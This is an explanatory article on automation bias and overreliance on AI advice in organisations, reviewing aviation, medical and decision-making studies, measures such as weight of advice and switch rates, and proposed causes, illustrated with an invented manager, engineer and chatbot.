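# Automation bias and overreliance on AI advice in organisations, and how they override specialist knowledge

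## What automation bias is and how it reaches organisational decisions

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than it deserves and to neglect evidence against it. Psychologists began studying it in the 1990s in pilots who used computerised aids, and researchers have since looked for it in doctors, recruiters and chatbot users. It matters to organisations because the people with authority to decide often lack specialist knowledge and have to get it from colleagues or paid advisers. Many decision makers now also ask an AI system, and its answer can replace a colleague's.

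In an invented example, a manager at a firm that builds warehouse machinery has to promise a customer a delivery date for a new control system. Her lead engineer, who has built two of these systems, tells her that this one needs twelve months. She pastes the project description, which doesn't mention safety certification, into a chatbot and gets back a tidy five-month plan with phases and staffing. She sends the plan to the engineer and asks him to account for the other seven months. He replies that most of the difference is safety certification, because the test laboratory has a queue and last time it rejected the first two prototypes.

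The engineer is the specialist, someone who knows the matter through training or experience. The manager is a non-specialist decision maker who has the authority to set the date but lacks the knowledge to work it out. The chatbot serves as a second adviser. The manager cannot check either figure from her own knowledge, but she can see that one comes with a staffing table and the other with a story about a laboratory. The engineer may be wrong, since engineers pad their estimates, and the manager is right to ask for reasons.

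### The main terms

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes automation bias as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. For example, a recruiter shows this bias when she has a candidate's excellent work sample and a low score from software, but bases her decision only on the score.

Automation bias is a tendency, whereas overreliance is the act of accepting AI advice that is wrong. A purchasing officer overrelies when he orders the quantity a forecasting tool recommends after the tool has wrongly counted one customer's bulk order as regular demand. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that overreliance is something people do, while trust is something they feel. Their definition of overreliance also includes giving AI a task that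 a person should have kept. Underreliance is rejecting AI advice that is right, as when a bank employee dismisses a correct fraud warning because the last four were false.

Appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For example, an accountant relies on software appropriately when she accepts its matches for two hundred invoices but rejects the one where it has confused dollars with euros. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition in which people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. In a laboratory one person does both, but in the delivery-date case the engineer may be able to tell that the plan is wrong while the manager is the one who acts.

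In *Automation*, a late-1990s report to NASA, the psychologist Skitka distinguished two errors that automation bias can produce. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated recommendation, as when a contract manager sends a termination notice because the software shows a deadline has passed, although the signed contract in the same folder gives a later date. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a payroll clerk pays the same supplier twice because no warning appeared. Omission errors are harder to notice afterwards because nobody made a decision that others could question.

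### Justified trust

It can still be reasonable to rely on a system that is usually right. Suppose invoice software makes the correct match in 97 cases out of 100, and a clerk working alone manages 90. If the clerk accepts every match, the firm pays three invoices wrongly instead of ten. Each of the three is a case of overreliance in the sense just given, but the clerk's habit is a good one. Her conduct becomes questionable when she neglects evidence that a match is wrong, which is automation bias. For example, she might pay one of the three invoices in full with the attached delivery note in front of her, showing that half the goods never arrived.

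Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability, and distrust falls short of it. As an example of overtrust, they cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene after its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. As an example of distrust, they cite operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

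Trust alone does not determine what people do, however. Lee and See point out that an operator may trust a device but have no time to switch it on. People also sometimes follow a system they doubt, to save effort or stay out of trouble, and this matters more for organisations. A survey of how much employees trust an AI tool therefore gives only a rough idea of how often they act on its mistakes.

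Lee and See also call for functional specificity, which means that people should attach their trust to the particular functions a system performs well. This is manageable for an autopilot with a few modes, but much harder for a chatbot that answers questions on subjects as different as tax law and concrete.

### From cockpits to chatbots

By the 1990s flight computers flew the aircraft, navigated, worked out fuel-efficient routes and monitored for faults. The aviation industry and its regulators had pushed for this because human error caused many accidents. Skitka and her collaborators suspected that the aids removed some errors but introduced others, and one of her experiments supports this. Eighty students flew simulated trials containing 100 events requiring a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had a monitoring aid that announced the events, and half had only the instruments.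 The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed the wrong instruction an average of 3.92 times out of six, even though the experimenters had told them that the instruments were always accurate and the aid was not.

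Over all 100 events in the same experiment, however, the group with the aid did better, with about 89 correct responses against 84 for the group without it, so an airline that looked only at totals would have had some reason to keep the aid. The students relied on the aid too heavily even though they underestimated it, guessing that it announced about 81 per cent of events when the true figure was 94. These were students at a desktop simulation, but studies with professional pilots, including one built around a false engine-fire warning, found the same kinds of error.

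In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley distinguished between misuse and disuse of automation, a distinction the field still uses. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse, or underreliance, is the neglect or underuse of automation, and they named false alarms as a common cause. They used the term abuse for when managers and designers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. They argued that abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

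The idea next reached medicine through clinical decision support, software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions or suggests diagnoses. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 papers from several fields. Most of the research showed that people performed better overall when they used such systems, but the reviewers criticised researchers for often failing to recognise the new errors that came with them.

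Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found that correct software alerts reduced medical students' prescribing errors, while faulty alerts led to more errors than having no alerts at all. They asked 120 students in their last two years to prescribe for nine invented patients, each with one harmful drug on the list. Without alerts, the students missed the harmful drug in 49 per cent of cases. Correct alerts brought this down to 8 per cent. In a third condition, the software gave no alert for the harmful drug and warned against a safe one, and the students missed the harmful drug in 78 per cent of cases. They also left out the safe drug 64 per cent of the time, against 7 per cent without alerts. A standard drug reference was available throughout, and the researchers had advised the students to check it. The faulty software failed in every case,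 and no hospital would tolerate that for long, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to ordinary wards.

More recent medical evidence shows that the effect of AI support depends heavily on the task. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a Swedish trial in which AI support raised the number of cancers found in breast screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. He found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis. In it, doctors with access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 76 per cent, doctors without it scored 74, and the model alone scored 92. The doctors may have left good answers unused, which would be underreliance. Sánchez also reports that the evidence of harm from reliance on AI comes from smaller or weaker studies than the evidence of benefit in screening.

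Researchers were late to study automation bias in ordinary management decisions. When *Check the box!* (2023) examined software that preselects job applicants, its authors knew of no earlier study of the bias in that setting.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, differ from earlier aids in ways that directly affect who makes decisions. A cockpit aid or a prescribing alert covers one narrow task, and its user is usually a specialist who can check the advice against instruments or a reference book. Anyone can ask a chatbot about any field, so its advice can go straight to a manager who lacks the specialist's means of checking it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that language models give advice across fields in one consistent voice, and that users can hardly assess this advice without a way to check it in the relevant field. Ibrahim and colleagues describe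 an illusion of universal competence, in which a fluent answer looks the same whether the model handles the subject well or badly.

Specialists can over-rely on AI too. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. But they concede that evidence on overreliance on language models is still thin, that the known harms are often isolated incidents, and that the problem lacks good measures. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but Ibrahim and colleagues expect the remaining ones to be harder to catch because the output around them is more convincing.

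People do not generally believe whatever a computer shows them. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review by Hemmer and colleagues which found underreliance more common than overreliance, with large differences between contexts. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which experts tended to discount even superior advice and novices tended to follow even poor advice. If this pattern holds in organisations, the manager is likely to accept too much of the five-month plan and the engineer too little. Their disagreement does not show which of them is mistaken.

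### Three routes by which AI output displaces specialist knowledge

The engineer's twelve months can drop out of the decision at three different points.

Automation bias can affect the engineer's estimate before the manager hears it. Suppose the engineer thinks the work will take twelve months, but he consults the chatbot, sees five, begins to doubt his own estimate and hands in seven. If the manager then runs the same query, she will take the chatbot's figure and the engineer's as independent confirmation of each other. Nothing on file shows the engineer's original estimate. This route is the closest to the cockpit and prescribing experiments, in which the person who received the advice also had the means to correct it.

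Alternatively, the engineer may hold to his estimate of twelve months, and the manager may hear him out but still promise the customer five. She has the specialist's full view and gives it less weight than the AI's plan. She may be biased towards the AI, or she may have good reasons, for instance that his last three estimates were far too long. An observer cannot tell which from the decision alone.

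In the remaining case, the manager believes the engineer but promises five months anyway, because the organisation has made it difficult or risky to disagree with the AI. Perhaps the company's planning tool fills in the date, and an override, a decision that departs from the AI's recommendation, needs a written justification and a director's signature. Perhaps she expects to take all the blame for a late project if she overrode the tool, but only part of it if she followed the tool. This can happen even if nobody thinks five months is realistic. Parasuraman and Riley's notion of abuse comes close to this case, since the fault lies in how managers introduced the system. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise list organisations that treat AI systems as authoritative among the causes of overreliance.

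The routes often overlap. An engineer who knows that every override needs a director's signature may lower his estimate in advance, so the manager sees a specialist who agrees with the software. Finding out where the twelve months disappeared still matters, because a remedy for one route can miss another. Training the engineer to question AI output will not help if he already questions it and the approval form leaves out his judgement.

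### When displacement does harm

Overriding a specialist does harm only when the specialist knew better than the AI. If the control system really takes twelve months, the firm breaks its promise to the customer. But if a competent team could deliver it in five, following the engineer's estimate instead of the chatbot's plan would have added seven unnecessary months.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) builds this condition into the definitions behind its formulas. It counts overreliance only when a person's first decision was correct, the AI advice was wrong and the person switched. The reverse case is a person who starts out wrong, receives correct advice and doesn't switch. Someone who starts out wrong and then receives wrong advice doesn't count as overrelying, because they had no correct answer to lose, though the decision is still bad. This definition is narrower than calling every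 acceptance of wrong advice overreliance, and it suits experiments in which each participant records a first answer. It fits the manager poorly because she had no first answer of her own. The correct judgement she gave up, if there was one, was the engineer's. Identifying that loss requires comparing the AI's answer with what the best-informed person in the organisation would have said, which organisations seldom record.

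Estimates also vary in how wrong they are. If the engineer estimates twelve months, the chatbot estimates five, and the project takes nine, the engineer was only slightly more accurate. He may be right about certification but have an outdated idea of how long the programming takes. The result is known only late, and the decision itself affects it, since a team working to a five-month deadline cuts features and tests that a team with a year would have kept.

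## How reliance on AI advice is measured

To measure whether advice changed someone's mind, researchers need to know what the person thought beforehand. Psychologists use the judge-advisor experiment, which they first developed to study how people take advice from one another. The participant, called the judge, gives a first answer to a case, sees the answer of an adviser, which in recent studies is an AI system, and then gives a final answer. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), for example, participants judged whether a review was genuine or deceptive, saw a model's prediction and judged the review again. The two answers can also come weeks apart. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had pathology experts assess images without AI and then, weeks later, assess the same images with it.

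*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses the first answer to calculate the best result anyone could get by combining the person's own predictions with the AI's, and compares actual results with that benchmark.

However, asking participants for a first answer may change what they do next, because they have then studied the case and have an answer to defend. The experiments may therefore understate how far a manager will follow a chatbot when she opens it before thinking about the delivery date.

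### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers calculate the weight of advice, the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a buyer for a clothing shop expects to sell 100 coats, a forecasting tool predicts 160, and she settles on 130. She has moved 30 coats towards the tool's figure, out of a gap of 60, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the tool, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted its figure. The engineer who first estimated twelve months, saw the chatbot's estimate of five and submitted seven moved five months out of a gap of seven, which gives a weight of 0.71.

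Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about 30 per cent of the way towards advice on average, and a study of AI-assisted cancer risk assessment in which general practitioners moved about 54 per cent. They describe 50 per cent as generally rational when the advice is well meant and independent of the person's own estimate. That rule suits people whose adviser is about as skilled as they are, but someone who knows that the adviser is much better should move further. The same 30 per cent average could also result from everyone moving 30 per cent of the way, or from three people in ten adopting the advice outright and the other seven ignoring it.

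The weight cannot be calculated if the buyer's first estimate is already 160, because the denominator is zero. If she distrusts the tool so much that she cuts her order to 40, the weight is −1, and if she overshoots to 190, it is 1.5. Researchers often set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, which can hide strong reactions. An alternative formula uses absolute distances to keep every result between 0 and 1, but it loses the direction of the change. Under this formula, a buyer who drops from 100 coats to 40 and one who moves up from 100 to 120 both score 0.33.

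The weight of advice also does not measure whose estimate was right. It is the same whether the shop goes on to sell 160 coats, which would mean the buyer changed her estimate too little, or 100, which would mean she should not have changed it.

### Switching in yes-or-no decisions

In a yes-or-no decision, a person can only keep their first answer or switch, and researchers can compare both answers with the truth. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes two rates. The rate of correct switches is the share of cases in which the person switched, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. The rate of correctly keeping one's own answer is the share in which the person kept their answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

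In an invented test, an insurance assessor named Ruth judges whether 100 old claims were honest, and the firm already knows the truth about each. Ruth's first answer and the AI's are both right in 58 cases. Only Ruth is right in 12, only the AI in 22, and neither in 8. Without advice, Ruth gets 70 right, and the AI gets 80. After seeing the advice, she switches to the AI's answer in 18 of the 22 cases where only the AI was right, but also in 9 of the 12 where only she was right. Her colleague Tom starts with the same answers and makes the same 18 useful switches, but he switches wrongly in only 3 of the 12.

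| Who was right before the advice | Cases | Ruth right at the end | Tom right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Only the assessor | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Only the AI | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| Neither | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 79 | 85 |

Ruth ends above her own 70 but below the AI's 80, so the firm would have got slightly better decisions without her, while Tom beats the AI. Both have a correct-switch rate of 82 per cent, but when they were right and the AI was wrong, Ruth kept her own answer in 25 per cent of cases and Tom in 75 per cent. Someone who knew only the totals would do best to side with the AI in all 34 disagreements, which gives 80. Tom does better because he can often tell from the file that the AI has made a mistake.

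Ruth's overreliance ranges from 26 to 85 per cent, depending on which cases are counted. Her 9 wrong switches are 75 per cent of the 12 cases in which she was right at first and the AI was wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, which reviews 22 experiments, gives a formula that divides the wrong switches by all 34 initial disagreements, which yields 26 per cent. An older approach counts every wrong recommendation that a person ends up agreeing with. This adds the 8 cases in which Ruth and the AI made the same mistake separately, giving 17 out of 20, or 85 per cent. The review found ten studies that used the older approach and ten that used the one from Schemmer and colleagues, so readers can't compare overreliance figures from two papers without checking what each one counted.

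### Why agreement and override rates prove little

Organisations rarely have the data for any of these calculations. Decision software typically stores the AI's recommendation and the final decision, so a manager can calculate only how often the two match (the agreement rate) or differ (the override rate).

Suppose a third assessor, Nadia, starts with the same answers and switches to the AI's answer in 12 of the 22 cases where she should and 9 of the 12 where she shouldn't. She and Tom each agree with the AI in 87 cases and override it in 13, but Tom gets 85 right and Nadia gets 73. An assessor with the same starting answers who never looked at the advice would still agree with the AI in 66 cases. This agreement without influence is higher when the person and the AI are both more accurate. If each is right 95 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will agree in just over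 90 per cent of cases.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) calculates how much final accuracy can vary when people follow an AI's advice at a given rate. If the AI is right in 66.7 per cent of cases and people follow it in 66.7 per cent, their final accuracy can be anything from 33.3 to 100 per cent, depending on whether they override its good or bad advice. By the same arithmetic, following it in 90 per cent of cases gives a range from about 57 to 77 per cent.

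A low override rate may mean that the system is excellent or that the assessors have stopped reading the files, and the log looks the same in both cases. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* notes, researchers can't infer reliance when a person's first answer matches the advice, and they can't identify those cases unless the first answer was recorded. A study that reports only agreement therefore can't distinguish automation bias from agreement based on people's own judgement.

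Comparing decisions made with and without AI helps show how people would have done alone. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, the share of harmful drugs that students missed was 29 percentage points higher with faulty alerts than with no alerts. This difference estimates the average effect of faulty alerts, but it doesn't identify which prescriptions a student would have got right alone.

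Final accuracy can mislead too. Suppose an assessor with Ruth's first answers switches to the AI's answer in a fixed share *p* of all disagreements, regardless of who is right. She ends with 58 + 22*p* + 12(1 − *p*) = 70 + 10*p* correct answers, so her score rises the more often she switches. Schoeffer et al. make the same point in general terms in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, and add that two interventions can raise accuracy equally while one makes people follow the AI more and the other less.

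*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with AI advice based on several kinds of input. Adding written explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, participants correctly overrode it in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A reader who saw only the overall score might conclude that explanations had helped people spot bad advice.

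### Whether people with AI beat the better of the two

Ruth's result, better than a person alone but worse than the AI alone, is common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in units of their standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

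These averages combine two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy, compared with 73 per cent for the AI and 69 per cent for the two together. With pictures of birds, people were 81 per cent accurate, compared with 73 per cent for the AI and 90 per cent for the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. The experiments were not designed to test this hypothesis, but it fits the difference between Tom and Ruth.

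In most of these experiments, people chose from a fixed set of options, and people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19) but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Most of these experiments used AI that predates current chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers as of 26 October 2026. They found the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (a gain of 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (a loss of 0.35). The loss is based on only 171 of the results, because most experiments didn't test the AI by itself, and it shrinks to 0.20 when outlying experiments are excluded. Smaller experiments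 reported larger gains over people alone, so the average gain may be too high.

For the newer analysis, AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, and a second agent, built on another company's model, checked further samples. The second agent agreed with 83 per cent of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading, and found no wrong figures in the 30 papers whose data it rechecked. The researchers call for larger independent audits.

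Neither analysis shows that firms should remove people from decisions. Whichever performs better alone, the person or the AI, is a demanding standard for the two together, because an organisation often learns which was better only after the test. The studies also vary so much that an average is a poor forecast for any single workplace. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision, which is more like the engineer consulting the chatbot than a manager choosing between the chatbot and the engineer.

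### What studies still measure badly

To measure the manager's choice, a researcher would need the engineer's estimate from before he saw any AI output, the chatbot's estimate and the date the manager promised. Most experiments don't involve specialists. In the review of 22 studies, 20 used lay people, mostly online workers paid by the task. About 45 per cent of the studies set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and seven used a simulated AI. The reviewers also found that researchers pay more attention to overreliance than to underreliance and mostly study single sessions, although people's reliance may change as they get to know a system.

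Reliance on chatbots is harder to measure because they seldom give a single answer that a person can accept or reject. The manager might reject the five-month deadline but keep the plan's phases and staffing, and might never notice that it left out certification. She may also have asked six follow-up questions, so the advice came over several replies. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the model's text remains in the user's final version, and recording whether users open the sources or catch errors that researchers have planted. They also propose judging reliance by whether the user achieved the desired outcome. This helps when no answer is clearly correct, but it would count a sensible decision as overreliance if it turned out badly through bad luck.

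Researchers have often avoided these difficulties by asking people how much they trust the AI. The answers are somewhat related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between participants' ratings of their own reliance and how often they followed the AI's advice was 0.425, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The ratings accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often participants followed the advice.

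Ratings are even less useful for showing whether the reliance was appropriate. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people who felt more connected to the AI, a measure that included trust, were slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.26) but also slightly more likely to overrely (0.22), so a high score could accompany either good or bad use of the advice. Surveys that ask executives how much they rely on AI call for the same caution, because they record what executives believe about their own decisions.

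## Why people accept wrong automated advice

Psychologists have proposed several causes of automation bias, and each predicts different behaviour. Suppose a clerk follows her software's advice and pays a supplier twice. If she did so because she had stopped looking at the invoices, the mistake should be more common when clerks are busier. If she looked at both invoices but decided that the software must know better, her opinion of the software matters more than her workload. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people follow a system without consulting the evidence against it, from strong automation bias, in which they have seen that evidence and follow the system anyway.

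### Attention withdrawn from a reliable system

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explain automation bias mainly through attention. An operator who has watched a system work correctly for weeks learns that checking it rarely finds a fault, so she attends to tasks that seem to need it more. Usually nothing goes wrong, which strengthens the habit. When the system does fail, her attention is on something else. Parasuraman and Manzey relate the bias closely to complacency, in which people who supervise a system notice fewer malfunctions than people who do the task by hand, and they trace both to too much trust in the system.

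If this account is right, people will miss most when a system has been reliable and other work competes for their attention. That fits the omission errors from the student flight experiment in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), where people with the monitoring aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a 1998 study in which experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones, as one would expect if people learn from experience to stop looking.

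Competing tasks can't be the whole cause, however. In a 2017 review, Lyell and Coiera found automation bias among people who had only one task to do, such as looking for cancer on a scan or interpreting a heart tracing with a computer's help.

Lapses in attention also explain commission errors less easily, because a recommendation gives people a reason to check. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco and received a false message that an engine was on fire. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of an engine fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down. In a later questionnaire, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

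These pilots knew the rule and broke it. They may not have looked at the other indicators, or may have looked without taking in what they saw. They may also have noticed the normal readings but given the message more weight. Parasuraman and Manzey found little evidence on whether people who see contradictory information give it too little weight or fail to process it. Aviation Today suggests that self-doubt may also play a part, because a pilot who sees a message he can't explain may assume that he has fallen behind events rather than that the computer is wrong.

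### The cost of checking

Skitka and her collaborators think that people use automated advice as a shortcut because checking takes effort. Sometimes the shortcut makes sense. Suppose a wrong invoice match costs a firm £200, and a £5 check by a clerk always finds the mistake. If the software is wrong in 3% of cases, each check prevents an average loss of £6, so checking is just worthwhile. If a better version is wrong in 1% of cases, each check prevents an average loss of only £2. The firm would then save money if it stopped checking invoices, but nobody would catch the remaining mistakes.

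If people accept wrong advice because checking it takes effort, they should check less when contradictory evidence is harder to reach and when a device can check for them. In the best-known experiment on this point, Degani and Palmer (1991, *Electronic checklists*) compared a paper aircraft checklist with two electronic versions in a NASA flight simulator. In one electronic version, pilots touched each item on a screen and the computer then verified it. The more automatic version checked the aircraft's state and marked the completed items itself, so the crew handled only the items that the system couldn't sense or found incomplete.

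*Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications* (Segal, 1994) describes a simulated emergency after take-off. A fire warning appeared for nine seconds and went out, with no other sign of fire. Both engines lost performance, but the right one produced very little thrust, so shutting down the left engine was a mistake. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, concluded from this simulation that making checklists more automatic discourages crews from gathering information and may lead to dangerous errors.

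Later writers often report that 75 per cent of pilots with the automated checklist made the mistake, compared with 25 per cent of those with a traditional one. The experiment had only 12 two-person crews, four for each type of checklist, so 75 per cent means three crews. According to Segal, one of the four crews with a paper checklist shut down the left engine, as did five of the eight with an electronic one. If four of the eight crews in the automated and traditional groups would have made the mistake with either checklist, chance alone would put three or more of them in the automated group about 24 per cent of the time (17 in 70).

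Segal adds that Mosier did not rigorously test the result statistically. An experienced pilot who observed every flight from the cockpit rated the crews with the automatic checklist highest, including 4.3 out of 5 for communication and decision making, compared with 3.88 for the crews with the paper checklist. All twelve crews landed safely. The emergency was also more complicated than later summaries suggest. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a checklist that wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, whereas Segal describes crews trying to interpret a brief warning while both engines were failing. The crews that left both engines running discussed more information about the state of the aircraft, which fits the idea that checking protects against error. However, the experiment included too few crews to prove the hypothesis and is more useful as a source of it.

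Clinical studies have more participants and generally smaller effects. Rosbach and colleagues report that clinicians abandoned a correct judgement for wrong computer advice in 6 to 11 per cent of cases in the research reviewed by Goddard and colleagues. They also cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice made an incorrect clinical judgement 26 per cent more likely. This is a relative increase, so a doctor who would otherwise get 20 cases in 100 wrong would get about 25 wrong.

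The review by Goddard and colleagues lists inexperience, mental workload, trust in the system and interface design among the possible causes of the bias. Lyell and Coiera looked at complexity, because even people with a single task can find the system's answer hard to verify. A doctor can quickly look up a maximum dose, but may need to reread a whole scan to check a computer's conclusion about it. Few studies had measured complexity, so Lyell and Coiera's review could not establish how much it matters.

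In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, which varied complexity, faulty alerts increased errors more in the simplest scenarios than in the harder ones taken together. Jovchevski and colleagues report that in the simplest scenarios, faulty alerts raised omission errors by 33.3 percentage points and commission errors by 65.8. Over all scenarios the increases were about 29 and 57 points, so the combined increases for the complex and interrupted scenarios must have been smaller. Perhaps students already missed so much in the harder cases that the software could add fewer errors. Jovchevski and colleagues also report that students made commission errors partly because they looked at less of the information that could have exposed the faulty alerts. Since a drug reference was at hand throughout, even a small effort seems to put people off checking.

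### Belief that the system knows better

People may also follow a system because they think its judgement is better than theirs. If so, those who think most highly of computers should make the most commission errors, and people should sometimes follow wrong advice even when the evidence against it is in front of them.

Many people start with a high opinion of automated systems. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Dzindolet and others, who asked participants to predict how well an automated aid and a human assistant would do at the same task. Most expected the aid to do much better. The researchers also told participants that the aid had made twice as many errors as they had, and explained to some of them why it might err. Those who heard the explanation trusted the aid more. Knowing the cause of a mistake may make it seem excusable, even when mistakes are frequent.

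In one of the early studies by Skitka's group, a belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted whether people would follow a recommendation that contradicted the available information. In a flight experiment the group published in 2000, the relationship was weak. The researchers' explanation was that people in the early study had all the relevant data within easy reach, so vigilance mattered little. It matters more when people have to find the information themselves. On this reasoning, beliefs about computers should strongly influence the manager who already has both the chatbot's five-month plan and the engineer's objection on her desk.

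A 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and others tested whether the label "AI" is enough to change a decision. Participants in a game studied a stranger's past choices, judged what the stranger would do next, and then decided whether to cooperate. In the fourth round, some received advice labelled as coming from an AI or from an expert. Among participants who thought the stranger was very likely not to cooperate, 6 per cent cooperated without advice, compared with 44 per cent when the AI advice encouraged them to. The same encouragement from an expert had no significant effect. These participants had seen the evidence and formed their own view, so inattention is a poor explanation. They may have assumed that the AI had information about the stranger that they lacked.

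Jovchevski and colleagues treat the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues as another example of strong automation bias. The 28 experts made 560 estimates with AI help, and in 67 of them they adopted an AI recommendation that contradicted their earlier assessment. The change made the answer right in 29 cases and wrong in 38. Those 38 are about 7 per cent of all the assisted estimates, but more than half of the cases in which the experts switched to the AI's answer.

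Part of that 7 per cent may be unrelated to the AI. The experts saw the images again after two weeks, and such estimates vary a good deal, so some experts might have changed their answers anyway. A second round without AI would have shown how many. Deferring could also be sensible for an expert who was unsure of her first answer, but Jovchevski and colleagues argue that low confidence does not excuse ignoring a known weakness in the system. They imagine a loan officer who knows that a scoring system was trained on data with too few people in irregular work. He judges such an applicant creditworthy, without much confidence, and then accepts the system's high-risk score because it has usually been right. He has reason to seek advice when he is unsure, but he also knows of a flaw that makes the system less reliable for this applicant.

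### Responsibility felt to lie elsewhere

People tend to put less effort into a task when they share it with others. For example, they clap and cheer less loudly in a group than alone. According to Aviation Today, Skitka and her collaborators suggest that a computer can have the same effect as a human team member, because the person at the controls feels that some of the responsibility belongs to the machine.

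If people accept wrong advice partly because they don't make the effort to check it, they should make fewer errors when they expect to answer personally for the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000 with students in a flight simulation. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than the others, so some of the errors happened because people didn't make an effort they could have made. But the experimenters knew the right answer to every event and could judge accuracy fairly, which employers often can't do.

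Skitka's group found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that an automated aid failed to announce (omission errors) and to follow its wrong instructions (commission errors). If two people checked independently and each missed 41 per cent of unannounced events, both would miss the same event only about 17 per cent of the time. Each crew member may have relied on the other as well as on the computer, or both may have stopped looking for the same reason. In the same experiment, training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A warning about bad advice can help someone who is looking at the advice, but it helps less when nothing signals a problem.

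### Workload and time pressure

Studies conflict on whether people rely more on advice under time pressure, when they have less time to check it. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Rice and others in which people depended more on automation when time was short, and a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey in which they depended on it less. Research on anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a figure one has just seen, is also mixed. Time limits kept people closer to the figure they had first seen when they used AI to predict students' performance, but time pressure made no significant difference in research on how consumers judge prices.

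In their own experiment, Rosbach and colleagues had the pathology experts assess half of the images under a time limit. Time pressure did not make the experts switch from a right answer to a wrong one more often, but when they did switch, their estimates were further from the truth. Their estimates also generally moved closer to the AI's figure. This reliance on the AI improved their average estimate, making up for much of the accuracy that the time limit cost them when they worked alone, but it made their worst estimates worse.

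Studies of time pressure may conflict partly because AI advice takes longer to use in some situations than in others. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and checking it takes ten minutes, a hurried person will accept it. If the same person first has to open another program and read a page of output, they may skip the AI and use their own judgement.

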